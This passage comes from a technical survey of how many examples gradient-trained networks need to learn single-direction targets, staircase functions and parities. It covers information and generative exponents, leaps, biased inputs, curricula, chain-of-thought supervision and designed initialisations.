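where c_i is the product of the two functions' i-th Hermite coefficients divided by i!. While α is small, the first term dominates. Its derivative, p·c_p·α^(p−1), is the signal that pulls w towards v. At an overlap of 0.01, and with the constants left out, the signal is 1 for p = 1, 0.01 for p = 2 and 0.0001 for p = 3.

### The waiting time and the step size

Let t be the number of steps multiplied by the step size. With all constants set to 1, the overlap follows

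dα/dt = α^(p−1)

as long as it is small. For p = 1 it grows at a constant rate and reaches ½ in a time that does not depend on d. For p = 2 it grows exponentially and takes a time of about ½ ln d. For p of at least 3 the growth is very slow at first, and the time is about d^((p−2)/2)/(p − 2).

The number of steps also depends on how large each step can safely be. One-pass training uses each example for one step and then discards it. The gradient on each example has length about √d and is nearly orthogonal to v. A step of size γ increases the overlap by γα^(p−1) on average, but scaling the weights back to length 1 then reduces it by an amount of order γ²dα. The increase exceeds the reduction only if γ is below α^(p−2)/d, which is d^(−p/2) at the starting overlap. For p = 1, the limit tightens to 1/d later in training, when the overlap is large.

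For p of at least 3, dividing the waiting time by the largest safe step size gives d^((p−2)/2)·d^(p/2) = d^(p−1) steps. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) proves that this many examples are necessary and sufficient for the overlap to become large, up to logarithmic factors. For p = 1 and p = 2, the number required is of order d. Once the overlap is large, order d further examples are enough to fit the target closely.

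For p = 3 and d = 10,000, with a step size of 10⁻⁶ and an initial overlap of α = 0.01, solving dα/dt = α² gives a time of 1/0.01 − 1/0.5 = 98 to reach an overlap of ½, or 98 million steps. Raising the overlap from 0.01 to 0.02 takes about half of those steps, and reaching 0.1 takes 90 million. At that point the neuron's correlation with the target is still about α³ = 0.001, so the loss barely changes during those 90 million steps.

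The calculation assumes that c_p and the starting overlap are both positive. With p = 3, a neuron that starts with a negative overlap first drifts towards zero, so only about half of the random neurons have a useful start.

The information exponent also doesn't account for the size of the coefficient. The function cos(2πz) has an exponent of 2, which suggests quick learning, but its degree-2 coefficient is only about 10⁻⁷. The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of this coefficient, so cos(2πz) needs around 10¹⁴ times more examples than a function with the same exponent and a coefficient near 1. Shamir's periodic targets are hard for the same reason, because their frequency increases with d and this makes the coefficient exponentially small.

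### When transforming the labels helps

One-pass training with the correlation loss uses each label only by multiplying it with some function of the input. A learner that transformed the labels first could have a stronger signal. For y = He₃(v·x), the squared label has a nonzero degree-2 coefficient, so its information exponent is 2 instead of 3. The cubed label does better still. Its correlation with v·x itself is

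E[He₃(z)³·z] = 324,

so its information exponent is 1.

The generative exponent p* is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. It is 1 for He₃. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* that p* never exceeds 2 for a polynomial, and equals 2 only if the polynomial is even. It can be higher for other functions. For example, z²exp(−z²) has a generative exponent of 4, the same as its information exponent, so no transformation of the labels lowers it.

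Ordinary training can transform the labels without anyone programming it to. Suppose it takes two steps on the same example, the first with step size η. The first step changes the weights by ηyσ′(w·x)x. This shifts the neuron's value of w·x on that same example by about ηdyσ′(w·x), since the squared length of x is close to d. The second gradient then contains

yσ′(w·x + ηdyσ′(w·x)) = yσ′(w·x) + ηd·y²σ″(w·x)σ′(w·x) + …,

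with higher powers of y in the later terms. On a fresh example the shift would be far smaller, because two random inputs have a dot product of only about √d.

The extra terms matter only if ηd is large enough. Tsiolis and colleagues show that, with a suitable activation, the number of examples needed to learn He₃ is the smaller of d² and d/(ηd)², up to logarithmic factors. When d = 10,000, a first step of η = 10⁻⁶ or less gives no benefit, and training needs on the order of 10⁸ examples. This falls to the order of 10⁶ at η = 10⁻⁵ and 10⁴ at η = 10⁻⁴, the largest step the theory allows.

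Training the two layers in turn can have a similar effect without repeating a step on the same weights. If the output weight first takes a step of size η, its new value contains ηyσ(w·x), so the gradient for the hidden weights on the same example contains y². For He₃, this helps once η exceeds about d^(−1/2). In a simulation with a single neuron and 50 inputs, Tsiolis and colleagues found the predicted pattern, with no benefit below a critical η and fewer examples needed as η rose above it.

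Their result may explain why the best known guarantees for gradient descent with very small steps on a fixed dataset still depend on the information exponent, even though the method reuses every example at every step. If the reused examples contribute through terms that shrink with the step size, repetition alone would not be enough to remove that dependence.

The table gives the number of examples needed, up to constants and logarithmic factors, for two targets on 10,000 inputs. For He₃, p = 3 and p* = 1. For z²exp(−z²), both are 4.

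| Training method | Examples | He₃ | z²exp(−z²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, small steps | d^max(p−1, 1) | 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| One pass, smoothed loss | d^max(p/2, 1) | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |
| Each example used twice, large first step | d^max(p*−1, 1) | 10⁴ | 10¹² |
| Transformed labels and perturbed weights | d^max(p*/2, 1) | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |

The method in the second row averages the loss over nearby weights, which strengthens the signal relative to the noise. It matches the lower bound for learners that can only estimate correlations with the label. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues, in the last row, matches the lower bound for all statistical-query learners. When they tested it on z²exp(−z²), the number of examples needed grew roughly like d², as predicted.

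### Staircases

A target with several terms can be much easier to learn than its hardest term alone. When the d input coordinates are ±1, a method that fits fixed features, such as a kernel method, needs at least order d³ examples to learn either x₁x₂x₃ or x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A trained network can learn the second with order d examples, because learning each term makes the next one easier to learn.

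To see how, consider one neuron with weights u₁, u₂ and u₃ on the three relevant inputs, all close to zero. Ignore the network's own output, and set the output weight and the derivatives of σ at zero to 1. The gradient for input i is the average of f(x)·x_i·σ′(u·x). For input 1, the term x₁ gives x₁·x₁ = 1, so u₁ grows at a constant rate. For input 2, the term x₁x₂ leaves x₁, whose correlation with σ′(u·x) is about u₁. For input 3, the term x₁x₂x₃ leaves x₁x₂, whose correlation with σ′(u·x) is about u₁u₂. The leading terms are therefore

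du₁/dt = 1, du₂/dt = u₁, du₃/dt = u₁u₂,

which give u₁ = t, u₂ = t²/2 and u₃ = t⁴/8. At t = ½ the weights are 0.5, 0.125 and about 0.008.

With x₁x₂x₃ alone, the first two equations change to du₁/dt = u₂u₃ and du₂/dt = u₁u₃, so each weight grows only in proportion to the product of the other two. With 10,000 inputs and starting weights of 0.01, the growth rate is 0.0001, as it was for p = 3.

*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) turns this into a general condition. A target has the merged-staircase property if we can order the terms of its Fourier expansion so that each introduces at most one new input. The terms can have high degree. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the property because its last term contains no new input. But x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ does not, because its second term introduces two new inputs.

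As d grows, training a wide two-layer network in one pass on order d examples approaches an idealised process in which the relevant weights start at exactly zero. If the target lacks the merged-staircase property, some of these weights never leave zero. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, the weights for x₂ and x₃ are stuck because each can move only once the other is nonzero. The property is therefore necessary for these networks to learn a fixed target with order d examples.

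The property is also almost sufficient for a target to be learnable. One exception is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, which stays the same if we swap input 1 with 2 and input 3 with 4. The idealised process preserves this symmetry in every neuron, so u₁ = u₂ and u₃ = u₄. The network must then give x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ equal coefficients, although only the first is in the target. Such exceptions depend on exact coincidences, so if we draw the coefficients of a target with the property at random from a continuous distribution, the target is learnable with probability 1, for suitable activations.

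In a simulation, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 100 inputs and 100 neurons on the four-step staircase that ends in x₁x₂x₃x₄. The network learned the terms in order of increasing degree, and its progress closely matched that of the idealised process.

### Larger leaps

A target's leap is the smallest number L for which we can order its terms so that each adds at most L new inputs. The staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1, x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2, and x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ has leap 3. A parity of k inputs has leap k.

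Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that the time needed to learn a target of this kind is d^max(L, 2), up to logarithmic factors. Since each example takes order d operations to process, this corresponds to d^max(L−1, 1) examples, the one-pass rate for a single direction with p = L. They prove a version for Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks, under technical assumptions about training. The network learns the relevant inputs in stages, and training stalls near a saddle before each new group, so the largest leap accounts for most of the time.

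Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove a lower bound for any network whose training treats all orderings of the inputs alike, including deep ones. Suppose the target depends on a fixed set of inputs and has a leap larger than ℓ. Then the probability that noisy gradient descent brings the average squared error below some constant is at most

(CηR/2τ)·√(T/d^(ℓ+1)) + C/d^(ℓ+1),

where C depends on the target, R is the clipping radius and T is the number of steps. If the step size, R and the noise level τ stay constant as d grows, training needs order d^(ℓ+1) steps. For x₁x₂x₃ we can take ℓ = 2, which gives order d³.

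The proof takes the set of all inputs that training can reach through leaps of at most ℓ and subtracts their contribution from the target. Every remaining term contains at least ℓ + 1 inputs outside this set. Reordering those inputs spreads each term over on the order of d^(ℓ+1) positions, so the alignment of what remains is at most of order d^(−(ℓ+1)).

The sign-based training of Kou and colleagues learns a parity in order log d steps, which is consistent with the lower bound. The bound counts steps at a fixed gradient precision, but their method needs fewer steps because its batches grow with d, making each gradient much more precise.

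### Trading width for examples

More neurons can also make up for less precise gradients. Singh and colleagues reach their width of order d^(k−1)τ², for an error of τ in each gradient entry, by connecting each neuron to a pool of only s inputs. This raises the useful coefficient to order s^(−(k−1)/2), so smaller pools allow larger errors. But for every relevant input, some pool must contain the other k − 1, and covering all the possibilities takes order (d/s)^(k−1)·log d neurons.

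At one extreme, order k neurons connected to all the inputs are enough, but their gradients must be very precise. At the other, order d^(k−1) neurons can learn with gradient errors of constant size. Since order k neurons are enough to represent the parity, most of the neurons in the wider network serve only to find the relevant inputs.

If the gradient error comes from averaging N new examples, τ² is about 1/N, and the trade-off becomes

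N × width ≈ d^(k−1),

up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the width would then halve the number of examples. The result of Kou and colleagues lies at the narrow end of this trade-off, with a width that does not grow with d and order d^(k−1) examples.

Converting precision into a number of examples assumes that averaging over N examples works as described during training. It does when the weights are fixed, but during training each example contributes a gradient at slightly different weights. The formula also uses a measure of width that ignores the signs of the weights. For the ordinary measure of width, the proven lower bound is smaller by a factor of d.

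Singh and colleagues tested the prediction on parities of three inputs, with d between 5 and 11. They summed the estimated width over training steps until the network was accurate, and the total grew roughly like d². The range of d is too narrow to determine the exponent, since d² changes by less than a factor of five across it. The width estimates are also only upper bounds.

With 10 inputs, wider representations always fitted the training data in fewer steps. Extra width also made accuracy on new inputs improve faster, but only up to a certain point, beyond which it slowed improvement again. Singh and colleagues suggest that a wide network can fit the training data using its output weights alone. This removes the error signal that would otherwise adjust the hidden weights to pick out the relevant inputs.

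### Does rescaling weak gradients shorten the wait?

If the gradient is weak but accurate, an optimiser that enlarges it saves many steps. Sign-based updates do this most directly, by moving a weight as far for a small gradient entry as for a large one. With the activation z^k, the gradient for each relevant weight is proportional to the product of the other k − 1, so one small weight slows the rest under ordinary gradient descent. Sign-based updates also prevent this slowdown.

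Rescaling does not make the gradient more accurate, however, and an inaccurate gradient is of little use at any size. Chen and colleagues calculate how many examples one step needs. For a target with information exponent p, a single example's gradient has an average component of about d^(−(p−1)/2) along v and a total length of about √d. The squared cosine of the angle between the gradient and v is therefore about d^(−p). Averaging over n examples raises it to about n·d^(−p). For a random vector it is already 1/d, so the step is informative only if n is at least d^(p−1).

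One-pass training uses the same number of examples. For p = 3 and 10,000 inputs, it takes roughly 100 million small steps in sequence, while the large-batch method takes a few large steps on batches of about 100 million examples, which can be much faster on parallel hardware.

With small batches, taking the sign of the gradient or using Adam doesn't even reduce the number of steps. In the ReLU network with ±1 weights, a single example's gradient entry is already +1, −1 or 0 times the output weight. If the output weight is 1, taking the sign changes nothing, and the average movement towards the target is still only 0.0004 of a full step in the example with 101 inputs. Adam divides each entry by a running estimate of its typical size. Here that size comes almost entirely from noise and is about the same for every input, so dividing by it does little more than change the step size.

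Reusing examples can reduce the amount of data needed for Gaussian inputs because it brings in powers of the label. For a parity, these powers add no information, since the square of a ±1 label is always 1 and its cube is the label itself.

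## What changes make the hard targets learnable?

Starting from weights of ±1 makes parities learnable only when they involve nearly all the inputs, and reusing examples helps little when the labels are ±1. Other changes help more. The hardness proofs assume uniform inputs, labels that give only the final answer, random symmetric starting weights and gradients of limited precision. When one of these assumptions doesn't hold, a network can sometimes learn even a large parity efficiently.

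### Biased inputs

Suppose the inputs are still independent, but each has mean μ instead of zero, so that it equals −1 with probability (1 − μ)/2. Let S contain k inputs. The parity χ_S then has mean μ^k. If i is in S, the two copies of x_i in χ_S(x)x_i cancel, which leaves a product of k − 1 inputs with average μ^(k−1). If i is not in S, the product has k + 1 inputs and averages μ^(k+1). Subtracting the product of the two means, μ^k·μ, gives the covariance:

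Cov(χ_S, x_i) = μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²) if i is in S, and 0 otherwise.

For independent ±1 inputs with mean μ, the covariance between a parity of 10 inputs and any one of them is 0.074 at μ = 0.9 but only 10⁻⁹ at μ = 0.1. Estimating it with a standard error one fifth of its size would take about 800 examples in the first case and 2.5 × 10¹⁹ in the second.

| Mean μ | 3 inputs in S | 10 inputs in S | 50 inputs in S |
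|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.0015 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.074 | 0.0011 |
| 0.98 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.015 |

Larger parities need a stronger bias. The best choice is μ² = (k − 1)/(k + 1), which gives a signal of about 0.74/k. The signal then shrinks only polynomially with k, even for a parity of half the inputs.

### Training on biased inputs first

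A network trained only on biased inputs learns the parity only on such inputs. In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) trained fully connected networks on strongly biased inputs. The training loss fell to zero, but the networks still made errors on uniform inputs. With 100 coordinates and μ = 0.9, a biased input typically contains about five −1s and almost never as many as 20, while a uniform input contains about 50. A learner can tell from the biased examples which coordinates matter, but it can't determine the labels of balanced inputs unless it already knows that the target is a parity.

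Cornacchia and Mossel therefore use a curriculum, a deliberate ordering of the training data. The network trains first on biased inputs, which makes the hidden weights for S stand out, and then on uniform inputs, which lets the output weights fit the right function of the inputs in S. For even k, they prove that a two-layer ReLU network with about k neurons learns the parity in order d³k⁸ operations, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent of d stays fixed as k grows, whereas the exponent that noisy gradient descent needs on uniform inputs increases with k. This bound holds for a variant of the hinge loss that subtracts the average label and the average output. With the ordinary hinge loss, the bound rises to order d¹⁹.

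The method needs much less computation in experiments. A network with 100 hidden neurons learned a parity of 20 out of 100 inputs in 16,000 epochs, starting with μ = 0.95. Its error on uniform inputs stayed at ½ throughout the first stage and dropped quickly in the second. Without the curriculum, the network was still at chance after 25,000 epochs. For a parity of 10 inputs, training took more than 100,000 steps when the initial bias was close to zero, and also when 99.9% of the input bits had the same value. The covariance formula predicts slow training in both cases, since the covariance vanishes at μ = 0 and at μ = ±1.

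The curriculum works only if the biased examples follow the same rule as the uniform ones. Cornacchia and Mossel construct targets that equal one parity on inputs with few +1s and a second parity, over entirely different coordinates, on all other inputs. For any curriculum with a fixed number of stages, they can place the boundary between the two cases so that examples in the early stages almost never follow the second parity. Noisy gradient descent with polynomial resources then fails if the number of coordinates in the second parity grows with d.

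This kind of curriculum also requires labels for examples from any chosen distribution. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) instead uses a single dataset in which a small share ρ of the examples is biased towards +1 and the rest is uniform. Counting the −1s in each example identifies the biased ones, so a curriculum can present them first. In random order, they make up only a share ρ of each batch, so their signal is ρ times as strong as in a batch of only biased examples.

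For parities of a constant size k ≥ 6, about d noisy steps are enough if the biased examples come first. If ρ is about d^(−3−δ) for some δ > 0 and the examples come in random order, any fully connected network with about d parameters needs at least order d^(1+δ) steps. The theorem proves that the curriculum saves steps, but not that it saves data. In the range where both results apply, the curriculum uses more than d¹⁰ examples, while other methods learn a parity of six inputs from about d⁵ examples.

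In experiments by Abbe and colleagues, the curriculum reduced the data needed. With 100 inputs, μ = 0.98 and 1% biased examples, 100,000 examples were enough to learn every parity they tried. In random order, a parity of five inputs took about a million examples when biased ones were very rare. When half of the examples were biased, the curriculum took more steps than random order. It also hardly helped with the target ½(x₁x₂ + x₁x₂⋯x₆), because it mainly speeds up learning of the lowest-degree term.

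### Relevant inputs that move together

The examples need no special order if the mixture gives a strong enough signal by itself. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) take an odd k and draw half of the examples from the uniform distribution. In the other half, the k relevant inputs are either all +1 or all −1, so the label equals each of them. Over the whole mixture, every relevant input therefore has a correlation of ½ with the label, however large k is, while the irrelevant inputs have no correlation with it.

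The first gradient step turns some neurons into functions of the sum over S, and later steps combine these neurons into the parity. Daniely and Malach prove that this works for k up to order d^(1/10). They also prove that no linear classifier on a fixed, polynomial-sized set of features can learn the parity for every S unless its weights are enormous, so neural networks are more powerful than kernel methods on this task.

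But a learner could find S from the input distribution, without labels, because any two relevant inputs have a correlation of ½ and all other pairs have none. Biased inputs do not reveal S in this way, because every input has the same distribution.

### Random biases

All these distributions are designed to help the learner. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions*, instead draw each input's mean independently from the interval between −η and η, without regard to the target. For any fixed function of k inputs, with high probability, each relevant input then has a first-order coefficient of at least order η^(k−1). If k and η are constant, a two-layer ReLU network can learn the function from about d² examples, whatever its leap.

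For a parity of k inputs, the coefficient of one relevant input is roughly the product of the means of the other k − 1. With η = ½, its typical magnitude is about 0.03 for k = 3 and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for k = 10. Random biases therefore help with sparse parities but not with parities where k grows with d.

In an experiment with 50 inputs and the target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂⋯x₆, a network trained on uniform inputs learned x₁ and then went through long plateaus. The plateaus gradually disappeared as η rose to ½.

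A similar result holds for Gaussian inputs and a target g(v·x) with one hidden direction v. A random shift of the input mean replaces g(z) by g(z + μ), where μ is the shift along v. For the third Hermite polynomial,

He₃(z + μ) = He₃(z) + 3μHe₂(z) + 3μ²z + μ³,

so the shift creates a linear term and lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1. For a broad class of smooth functions, Cornacchia and colleagues prove that order d examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if training uses shifted inputs first and unshifted ones later. Rapid oscillation remains a problem, however. After any shift, the linear coefficient of cos(2πz) is still at most 2 × 10⁻⁸.

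Cornacchia and colleagues conclude that hard targets are rare. This is true in that a random shift almost always makes a given target easier, but every fixed set of biases has its own hard targets. One example is the product of (x_i − μ_i) over the inputs in S, where μ_i is the mean of input i. Under those biases, this product is uncorrelated with every function that leaves out at least one input in S. The ordinary parity has the same property for uniform inputs.

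### Many copies of the same information

Natural inputs are also redundant. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and groups of genes switch on together. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) models this redundancy with N hidden ±1 variables that determine the label. Each of the d observed inputs is a noisy copy of one hidden variable. If N stays constant as d grows, the copies are reliable enough and each hidden variable has a sizeable share of them, a two-layer network can learn any function of the hidden variables from a number of examples that grows only as a power of log d. The proof assumes that the layers are trained one after the other, with Gaussian starting weights and polynomial activations.

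The reason this works is easiest to see with perfect copies. If each of the N hidden variables has d/N exact copies, a neuron's weights on each group of copies add up, so the neuron behaves like a Gaussian neuron with N inputs. For a parity of three hidden variables, the squared threshold coefficient therefore averages 0.022 whatever the value of d, compared with about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ for a parity of three out of 100 independent inputs.

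By the same argument, the parity of all N hidden variables is as hard to learn as the full parity on N inputs, despite the redundancy. The network in the theorem needs on the order of 2^N neurons. Estimates put the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the data vary, at about 15 for MNIST's 784-pixel digits and about 50 for CIFAR-10. A width of 2^50 is impractical, so redundancy alone cannot explain why networks learn to classify photographs. The labels must also be much simpler than an arbitrary function of 50 variables.

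Cornacchia and Massoulié also trained both layers of their networks together, as is usual. For a parity of three hidden variables with a fifth of the copies flipped, the number of examples needed stopped growing once d was large enough. They found the same pattern in gene-expression data from about 12,000 human cells, where using more than 200 genes hardly changed how accuracy improved with the number of examples. The task was to distinguish three well-separated cell types, so the result shows that extra inputs do little harm but does not test a hard target.

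### Labels that include the intermediate steps

A hard parity can become learnable on uniform inputs if the labels include intermediate results. A parity of k inputs can be computed with k − 1 products of two bits. For eight inputs, four products reduce the eight bits to four, two more reduce those to two, and a last product gives the parity. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that a recurrent network can learn a parity of d/2 inputs in polynomially many updates if the training data include these products, but needs exponentially many if they do not.

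Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, extend this to a one-layer transformer that generates the k − 1 products one at a time. To produce each new bit, the attention layer takes a weighted average of the earlier bits, and a fixed function φ, with φ(0) = −1 and φ(±1) = 1, maps that average to the output. If the attention falls equally on two bits a and b, the output is φ((a + b)/2) = ab, so training only has to find which two bits to multiply at each step.

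The attention weights start equal. The gradient for step m then contains the average of x_m x_α x_β over the data for every pair of earlier bits α and β. For the correct pair, x_m = x_α x_β, so the product is always 1. For nearly all other pairs it averages to zero, apart from a sampling error of order 1/√n with n examples. The correct positions therefore receive a gradient of order 1/d², however large k is. For a parity of 32 out of 64 inputs, 1/d² is 0.00024. With only the final label, the typical correlation between a function of unit size and a random parity of that size is at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

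Kim and Suzuki prove that one gradient step is enough if n is at least d^(2+ε) for some ε > 0 and the network receives the correct earlier bits during training (teacher forcing). If the network has to use its own earlier outputs, mistakes spread to later steps. It can still learn in log₂ k updates, one for each level of the tree, if a filter blocks later steps until the earlier ones give meaningful results.

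The lower bound for training without intermediate steps applies when k is proportional to d and the gradients may contain the worst possible errors of a given size. With exponentially many examples, training needs exponentially many updates. With d^(11+ε) examples, the bound guarantees only that training needs more than about d^(ε/4) updates. For d = 10,000 and ε = 1, that is ten updates, which is not much more than one. The bound is weak here because two different parities are not exactly orthogonal on a dataset of n examples. Their correlation is typically about 1/√n.

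In experiments, Kim and Suzuki trained a transformer on 100,000 examples of a parity of 32 out of 64 inputs. It made no progress when trained on the final label alone. Adding only intermediate labels improved the early steps but never the final answer. The transformer learned the parity when they combined intermediate labels with either teacher forcing or a filter.

This help is hard to obtain because whoever writes the intermediate labels must already know S. The labels don't need a rigid format, though. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), transformers learned even though the order of the steps varied from example to example, and the data and training time they needed grew roughly in proportion to k. Partial help can also be enough. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) points out that revealing one bit of a three-bit parity leaves a two-bit parity,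 which takes only about d examples to learn.

Training on intermediate steps can help even when the trained network doesn't write them out. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) compares small transformers trained to predict different things. Those that wrote out a chain of steps computed parities of up to 256 bits perfectly, but fell to chance when the chain was erased. Others were trained to predict the running parity at every position and answered without a chain, and 15 of 18 of these training runs succeeded. Transformers trained only on the final answer reached 66% accuracy for 8 bits and 50% for longer inputs.

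Two further papers prove that training can start with written steps and then remove them. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) shows this for a simplified one-layer transformer, and *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows it for one with log₂ k layers. In both cases, the trained network outputs the parity directly, without writing the steps.

### Weights designed to run another algorithm

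The last change replaces the random starting weights with designed ones, while keeping uniform inputs and ordinary labels. Abbe and Sandon designed a network that can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. Some of its weights serve as memory, and other parts form fixed circuits. For each example, the circuits use the memory and the example to compute what the algorithm would store next. They then set the neurons' values so that the gradient is nonzero at exactly the memory weights that must change. The gradient step writes the new values, and after the last example the network uses its memory to make predictions.

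A correctly predicted example produces no gradient, so the network would skip it and the algorithm would receive a distorted sample. Abbe and Sandon solve this problem in general by adding random bits to the input. For parities this is unnecessary, because Gaussian elimination can use examples with only one of the two labels.

The designer does not need to know the target, but the batches must be small enough given the precision of the gradients. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* shows that training is no more powerful than learning from statistical queries once bρ² is large, where b is the batch size and ρ is the error per gradient entry. For a batch of 1,000, this happens when the error is well above 0.03. Ordinary computer arithmetic is far more precise than that, so a lack of precision does not explain why ordinary networks fail to imitate Gaussian elimination.

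A randomly initialised network has no circuits designed to send gradients to chosen memory cells, and the designed network's imitation is also fragile. Abbe and Sandon show that training cannot learn parities if each step changes far fewer than d/log d weights, because it then cannot store enough about each example. They also show that when small random noise is added to the starting weights and to every step, accuracy falls towards ½ as the learning rate shrinks and the number of steps grows in proportion, provided that the derivatives of the loss stay bounded. Ordinary gradient descent, by contrast, usually gives similar results if it takes smaller steps but more of them. The designed network needs steps large enough to write to its memory, so its success is weak evidence about networks that learn by gradually reducing the loss.

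### Which of these changes occur in ordinary training?

Bias and redundancy are closest to ordinary practice, because natural data already have both. Training on intermediate steps is also common, since language models train on worked solutions as well as final answers. Some people sort examples by difficulty, but this isn't standard, and nobody trains networks that contain a hand-built computer.

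More data and larger models, the usual remedies, do not reliably help with parities. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained ordinary fully connected networks and transformers on parities of about half the input bits. The fully connected networks improved steadily with more data. But a transformer did worse with twice the width, twice as many training steps and 30 times as many examples. The larger transformer's accuracy on the training data was also low, so Paren attributes the result to slower optimisation.

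Gradient descent plausibly succeeds on natural data because correlations between inputs and labels rarely cancel as exactly as they do for a parity on uniform inputs. Training needs only a noticeable correlation to get started, and bias, redundancy or a low-degree term in the target can provide one. The theorems support this explanation only in part, because they cover independent inputs or a few hidden variables, and the resources needed for training in their settings grow exponentially with the number of relevant variables.

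A network can also do well on natural data without learning everything in the target, because the easy parts may be enough for high accuracy. Paren built datasets with several parities of different sizes and found that transformers coped well with noisy labels but struggled to learn the larger parities, even when these predicted the label very well.
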